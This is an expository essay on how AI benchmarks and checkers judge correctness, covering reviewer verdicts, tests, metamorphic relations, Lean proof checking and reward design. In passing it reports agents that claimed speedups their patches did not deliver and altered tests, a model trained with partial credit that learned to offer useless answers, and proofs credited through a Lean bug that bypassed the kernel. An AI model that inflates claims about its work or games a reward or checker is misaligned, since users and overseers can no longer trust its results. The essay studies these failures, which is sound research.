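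Simon Ritter of Azul, a company that supports Java software, told LeadDev that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion." He is partly right, but maintainers have to work with the code later, and a patch that is hard to change will take up more of their time. The person who reported the bug may not care about that. A working but ugly patch deserves its pass, and the maintainer is wrong to reject it, if the intended outcome is what the reporter wanted, but the pass is a false positive if the intended outcome is what the maintainers wanted. Only the rejections for broken code don't depend on whose wishes define the outcome.

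METR's adjustment in effect treats the reviewers' verdicts as measurements with error. Dividing by 0.68 is correct if reviewers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. In the example above, they accepted 21 of 56 passing patches, or 37.5%, which the adjustment raises to 55%. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, the share of good patches would be (0.375 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 47%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap in the example between 17 and 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

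Reviewers sometimes accept work that doesn't achieve what was claimed for it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied patches that AI agents claimed would make software faster, a claim anyone can check by timing the program. The team re-ran 30 merged patches, all of which had changed a test. Eighteen met the team's standard for delivering the improvement, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

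In one example from a study of 1,262 performance patches, an agent reported cutting a calculation in a scheduling program from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, another approved the patch, and the project merged it 1.1 hours after the agent submitted it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. Across all the patches, acceptance depended more on the agent's record in the project than on the features of the content or tests that the researchers classified. The acceptance rate rose from between 31% and 37% to 70% as that record improved.

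Reviewers also normally judge code before anyone depends on it. Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement therefore applies even more to a maintainer who only reads a patch than to a unit test, which runs the patch.

### What happens after the merge

Evidence about consequences has to come from code that people have merged and used. Several groups have followed such code, usually by tracking how soon somebody changes it. But a person may not have looked at the code before it was merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites earlier research that found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

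Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. They wanted to know whether AI-written code was disposable, meaning that developers merge it quickly and soon rewrite it. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects for about a year and also classified the purpose of each later change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether another pull request fixed a problem introduced by the merged one within 30 days. A language model checked the candidate fixes, and a human reviewer agreed with 90% of those it confirmed.

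All three compared agents' code with human code from the same projects. In the table, a number above 1 means the event happened sooner or more often to agents' code. The last row gives an odds ratio, and the others give ratios of the rates at which lines changed.

| Study | Event | Agents' code relative to human code (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line, with equal weight for each pull request | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
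| Xia and Miller | Any change to a line | 1.11 (0.85–1.45) |
| Xia and Miller | A change that reverts the code | 1.42 (0.57–3.54) |
| Xia and Miller | Any corrective change, including bug fixes and reverts | 1.49 (1.05–2.12) |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A confirmed fix within 30 days | 1.62 (1.10–2.39) |

Developers seem to correct agents' code more often than human code, but they don't seem to rewrite it sooner overall. The absolute differences are small. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found confirmed fixes for 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.34%). There is too little evidence on reverts to say much about them.

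Most merged code therefore needed no confirmed fix in its first month, whoever wrote it. This mildly supports the outcome view, but unnoticed bugs don't get fixed, and neither does unused code. A change doesn't necessarily indicate a problem either, since developers also change good code to add features.

Xia and Miller found some indirect support for review. In projects that merged more pull requests without any review, developers changed agents' code sooner relative to human code. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with an increase of about 6% in this agent-to-human ratio. This is only a correlation, and projects that skip review more often may differ in other ways. None of these studies can show whether METR's reviewers were right to reject particular patches, because a patch that never enters a project has no later history to follow.

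Even these results depend on how researchers analyze the data. Without equal weights, one enormous pull request can outweigh hundreds of small ones, and the difference Rahman and colleagues had found was no longer statistically significant. In a second study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 analyses of the same projects, each with a different but defensible set of choices. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that developers changed code by Devin, the most autonomous agent, sooner than human code. Only three of the 22 did when the researchers allowed for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

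The finding about corrections also depends on someone's judgment of which changes count as corrections. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on how the changes were classified. Sorting by keywords agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored about 0.7, which is roughly how well two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller used keywords, with a language model for unclear cases, and reported agreement of 0.94 with one researcher's labels for 100 changes.

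### Grading by reviewers instead of tests

Some benchmarks use reviewers from the start, because nobody knows how to write a unit test that checks whether a financial report is good. *GDPval* (2025) collects tasks from many occupations and has experienced professionals compare finished documents without knowing who produced them. On its public set of 220 tasks, each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, so this approach has the same difficulty as METR's baseline. The GDPval team trained a model to grade in the experts' place, and it agreed with them 66% of the time.

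That small difference makes automated grading tempting, and later projects have adopted it. *WorkFactory* (2026) has a language model compare two anonymous submissions for correctness, usability and professional quality. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also uses a model to judge GDPval tasks. It reports that three such models agreed on 72% to 77% of comparisons, although they may share blind spots. METR suspects that automated scores on GDPval tasks overstate usefulness much as SWE-bench scores do.

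FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, combines reviewers' judgments with tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote down in advance what they would require before merging a solution to each of 150 tasks. Programs check some requirements, such as whether the patch stays within certain files, and a language model checks others, such as readability. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but this figure comes from their own analysis, and they work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

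One FrontierCode task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The model fails because the maintainer required every line to go through the function, although users would see the same text either way. The requirement is sensible because if somebody later makes `LOG_WARNING` send its output elsewhere, the model's version will redirect only the first line of these warnings. But no run of the present program could reveal this problem, and that change may never happen.

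## Whether the author's judgment can be taken out of the checker

FrontierCode's builders wrote more of the maintainers' judgment into the checker, while other researchers have tried to leave the test author less to decide. Some add tests, which changes little about who decides what is right. Others check proofs step by step or time the program. Each of these methods takes some decisions away from the test author but still leaves at least one for the author to make.

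### More tests

A larger test suite can catch bugs that a smaller one misses, and a program can choose the added inputs instead of the author. But each input still needs an expected output, so the oracle problem remains. The groups that added tests to SWE-bench took the expected outputs from the human fix, so the contributor who wrote the fix decided what was right, perhaps without noticing.

Adding more test inputs doesn't remove the need for judgment. In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues began with a batch of model-written tests, which rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code that no test had yet run raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at deliberately altered versions of the human fix raised it to 251. But somebody has to decide whether each altered version is wrong or just a different correct fix, and in SWE-ABS three language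 models voted on that. The method also needs a human fix to start from, which the researchers list as a limitation.

A language model can also supply the expected outputs, which removes the human author. Gupta and Joshi report on Rajan's 2026 audit of tests that a model had written to repair weak suites. Of these tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution, so they replaced false positives with false negatives. Rajan's other results suggest that weak suites are common but often repairable.

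Anyone can run the reference solution against a test to see whether the test rejects it, but this won't reveal a test that accepts the reference and rejects every other good solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* uses a better check, releasing a repaired task only if a new solution, written blind from the edited instruction, passes the hidden tests. This shows that at least one solver could meet the tests without knowing what the original contributor did. The instruction now has to state requirements that the author had left out, but they are still the author's requirements, and the benchmark didn't change any of the reference solutions.

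### Relations instead of expected outputs

Metamorphic testing compares two outputs with each other instead of with expected outputs, so the test's author only needs to know how the two should be related. For example, shuffling a list doesn't change its median, so a tester can run a median function on [1, 2, 3] and then on [3, 1, 2]. A function that takes the middle element without sorting returns 2 and then 1. Because the results differ, the tester knows at least one is wrong without working out the median.

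The author still chooses the relations. Two others that seem safe are that adding 10 to every entry should add 10 to the median, and that reversing the sign of every entry should reverse the sign of the median. Here is how four programs fare:

| Program | Shuffle the list | Add 10 to every entry | Reverse every sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle element, no sorting | fail | pass | pass |
| Sorts, takes the lower median | pass | pass | fail |
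| Sorts, averages the middle two | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns the mean | pass | pass | pass |

The lower median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2. Reversing the signs gives [−4, −3, −2, −1] in order, and the lower median of that list is −3, not −2. The lower median therefore fails the third relation, under which reversing the signs of the inputs must reverse the sign of the output. An author who adds this relation requires averaging, just as an author who expects 2.5 does, but the requirement looks like plain mathematics. The mean also satisfies all the relations, so they can expose a wrong program but can't establish that a program computes the median.

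Xin's audit of answer checkers relied on the same idea, so nobody had to rule on each answer. But Xin first had to sort the kinds of rewriting into classes. One class included putting an answer in a box, adding units and wrapping it in words, and Xin reported the results for this class as ambiguity in what a checker is for, never as error. Across the checkers, acceptance ranged from 0% to 75.1% for boxed answers and from 0% to 100% for scientific notation. Xin writes that each checker was behaving as designed. If Xin had decided that every checker ought to read scientific notation, the same verdicts would have counted as failures. Xin concedes that assigning rewritings to classes "is a judgement". This is much less work than ruling on every answer, but each ruling covers thousands of verdicts.

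### Checking a counterexample

A property check tests the work directly for the required property, so it needs neither an expected output nor a second run. It works well for counterexamples. A counterexample to the claim that certain conditions guarantee a conclusion is an object that meets all the conditions but for which the conclusion fails, and a program can often confirm both.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) built such tasks from 6,748 theorems in undergraduate algebra and analysis by removing one condition at a time, which often makes a theorem false. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python checker for each altered claim, and 4,707 claims passed the team's filters.

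One of the theorems gives the simplest polynomial with √a + √b as a root, provided that a, b and ab are not squares. The altered claim drops the condition on a. A model trained on these tasks gave a counterexample over the rational numbers, a = 1 and b = 2, which the checker's author didn't need to foresee. Here b and ab both equal 2, which is not the square of a rational number, so the remaining conditions hold. The theorem's polynomial is then x⁴ − 6x² + 1. But √1 + √2 = 1 + √2 is also a root of x² − 2x − 1, which is simpler, so the altered claim is false.

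The team considered testing the checkers with unit tests but gave up the idea because judging the checkers' source code was slow and "largely subjective". Instead, one of the researchers, who has graduate-level training in the relevant areas, judged 177 answers from models. The researcher agreed with 99 of the checkers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections.

The team traced none of the four errors to a faulty checker. Both wrong rejections came from how the task was stated. In one, the instructions told the model to write `Matrix` where the checker needed `sympy.Matrix`. In the other, the model correctly answered that there was no counterexample, because the altered claim was still true.

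The two wrong acceptances are harder to excuse. The task called for a field, which is a kind of number system, and one accepted answer was a malformed field. The other answer met the conditions, but the conclusion also held for it, and the checker's main purpose is to reject such answers. Two errors in 101 acceptances is a good record, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, and only one person did the judging.

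The author's decisions also remain, because Gemini had to express each condition as code. Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "shifts, rather than removes, the dependence on a language model." They prefer it to having a model judge every answer because the checkers stay fixed, so people can audit them once.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. A core program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem. This removes more of the author's decisions than any test suite can. The author doesn't have to judge whether an argument is convincing or choose which inputs to test, since a proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them. The kernel also rejects a proof that contains an unsound step, even if the theorem is true, whereas an answer checker would pass a right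 answer reached by unsound steps.

The kernel certifies that a particular proof establishes a particular formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the steps around this check. Somebody translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean, a model attempts a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and a program counts the passes. The kernel cannot detect when the translation differs in meaning from the original problem.

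A problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean statements, shows how this happens. Let M be the set of numbers of the form a² + 1, and N the set of those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to find how the two sets are related. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}. So N contains all of M, along with the number 1.

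The Lean version states that M is strictly contained in N, which is the right answer. But it declares every number to be a natural number, and in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 4 is 0. That changes N:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
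| 4 | 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 12 + 5 = 17 |

In Lean, N is {5, 10, 17, …}. It no longer contains 2, which is in M, so the statement is false, and M now contains N instead. Even a model that can solve the original problem will fail, because it can't prove a false statement. Declaring the numbers to be integers would fix the statement without changing how the formula is written.

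Other mistranslations make any conclusion provable. A problem in an early version of CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, concerned an infinite string of letters whose smallest period is N. The Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no shift of fewer than N places leaves the string unchanged. But a shift of zero places leaves every string unchanged, so no string can meet this requirement. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. CombiBench's builders later corrected the Lean version.

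Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for such faults in five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 statements in all. The programs produced 4,833 findings, and in 398 cases they could prove mechanically that something was wrong. About half of the 398 seem to come from a single benchmark that used unproved axioms, which a solver could cite. The total of 4,833 counts several versions of the same benchmark separately, and most of the findings are only warnings, so it isn't an error rate. The most common warning is about possible division by zero, which matters because Lean defines 2/0 as 0. On one benchmark, a language model classified about a third of the warnings as false alarms.

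These faults can raise or lower scores. The team corrected 20 statements with proven faults and gave both versions to two models that write proofs. Neither model proved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one proved three of the corrected versions and the other proved two. On another benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered scores.

A model can also get credit for an unchecked proof because of a bug in the software around the kernel. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the `apply?` command could make the system report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Srivastava and Aggarwal wrote that a model can't trick a formal proof checker, which may still be true of the kernel, since these proofs bypassed it.

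### Checking what a statement means

Programs can detect unguarded subtraction, but a reader has to judge whether a formal statement means the same as a paragraph of English. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real, so a person still had to check them.

One sign of a bad translation is a proof that comes too easily. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes instructions for an AI audit of its statements, in which the model looks for subtle errors, tests special cases, and tries to find a simpler proof or disproof than the theorem ought to have. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case where an easy proof exposed a bad translation by accident. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial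 proof of the formal version of problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant.

*The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), which reports a geometry result with a Lean formalization, describes a deliberate search of this kind. Its researchers warn that definitions in Lean can "be empty or mean something other than intended." They had an agent running GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they believed was reachable, or to refute one of the published results that their proof assumed. The agent didn't prove the stronger result, but it found false claims in two of the published sources. The researchers then replaced sources one by one with formal proofs. Checking meaning usually comes down to people reading the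 formal statements, and the researchers did this themselves for their main results.

Researchers have begun to use formal proofs for ordinary programming tasks too. *SWE-Proof* (2026) provides a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and for the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The hidden tests missed around a quarter of the defects that formal verification caught. Coding agents resolved many more issues when they were given a correct specification, but they gained nothing from writing their own, because they left out some of the behavior that the issue required.

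The specifications in SWE-Proof come from a process that starts with a known correct patch. When the issue doesn't settle a question, such as whether a saved matplotlib figure should keep the link to its window, the specification can therefore reflect the patch author's decision. *SWE-Proof* calls the step from informal intent to a faithful specification "the open problem."

### Measured quantities

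Running times and game results come closest to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend. The author chooses only what to measure and under what conditions.

The choice of what to measure can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate. Nearly half of the merged performance patches that Qi and colleagues re-ran also changed what the program did. A checker that measured only speed would give full marks to a faster program even if it now returned something different.

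Zouak and colleagues document the problem in training, with a count instead of a time. Their checkers report separately whether a proposed counterexample meets each condition and whether the conclusion fails, so the team could measure partial success. It trained the same small Qwen model with two rewards. One gave up to 0.25 for the share of conditions met, 0.65 if the conclusion failed and 0.10 for correct formatting, and deducted 0.30 if the model answered "none". The simpler reward gave 1 if the conclusion failed. (Both deducted 1 for answers that the checker couldn't read.)

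| Answer, correctly formatted | Partial-credit reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every condition, and the conclusion fails | 1.00 | 1 |
| Meets no condition, but the conclusion fails | 0.75 | 1 |
| Meets every condition, but the conclusion holds | 0.35 | 0 |
| Meets no condition, and the conclusion holds | 0.10 | 0 |
| "None" | −0.20 | 0 |

In the main run, both versions of the model found valid counterexamples to about half of the test claims. The team then gave both versions 347 true theorems, for which the right answer is "none". The model trained with the simpler reward identified 65% of them as true, and the model trained with partial credit identified 34%. The gap averaged 33 percentage points over four runs.

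As the table shows, partial credit made even a useless counterexample worth more than "none", so the model learned to offer one whatever the claim. The mistake was to reward the number of conditions met, which had seemed a sensible measure of progress. Nothing in the study suggests that the checkers miscounted them.

Whether it was a mistake also depends on what the model is for. The model trained with the simpler reward gave up on 10% of the false claims, including the one about √a + √b, while the partial-credit model gave up on 2%. Someone who asks only about false claims has little reason to prefer the simpler-reward model. The difference on true theorems was also much smaller when the team asked directly whether each theorem was true or false. It averaged four points, and the partial-credit model did better in one of the four runs.

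The simpler reward is also flawed, because it ignores the remaining conditions. For the altered claim about √a + √b, it would give full credit to a = 1 and b = 4. The sum is then 3, and the theorem's polynomial isn't the simplest one with 3 as a root, so the conclusion fails. But b is a square, and the altered claim still requires that it not be. About 9% of this model's test answers made the conclusion fail while breaking a condition.

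### Asking and judging

Someone still has to choose which theorem to prove or which quantity to improve. People disagree about whether this is the same kind of judgment as choosing an expected output.

Those who think it is different can point out that a request isn't a verdict on anyone's work. An author who expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] may be guessing what will satisfy a user who never mentioned lists of even length, but a user who asks for the average of the middle two is saying what they want. Turner argues that a description becomes a specification when somebody gives it authority, and the person who wants the work done has that authority. An outcome can't count as a success until somebody wants it, so if people decide only what they want, the checker is as free of judgment as it can be.

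The opposing answer is that a checker can apply only what somebody wrote down beforehand, which may differ from what a person wants. Whoever translated the FormalMath problem presumably didn't want subtraction to stop at zero. Like an answer key that lists 92 as the product of 7 and 13, the mistake was in place before any model attempted the problem, and it causes correct work to fail. A general statement can also do more damage than a wrong expected output, because it applies to every input and its consequences are harder to foresee. For example, few people would guess that a rule about reversing signs excludes the lower median.

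Both answers are partly right. Alice, who wanted the median, and Bob, who wanted whatever was in the middle position, can't be wrong about what they want, but Alice can write a property that doesn't express it. If she would be happy with the lower median but includes the rule about signs, her checker will reject work she would have accepted.
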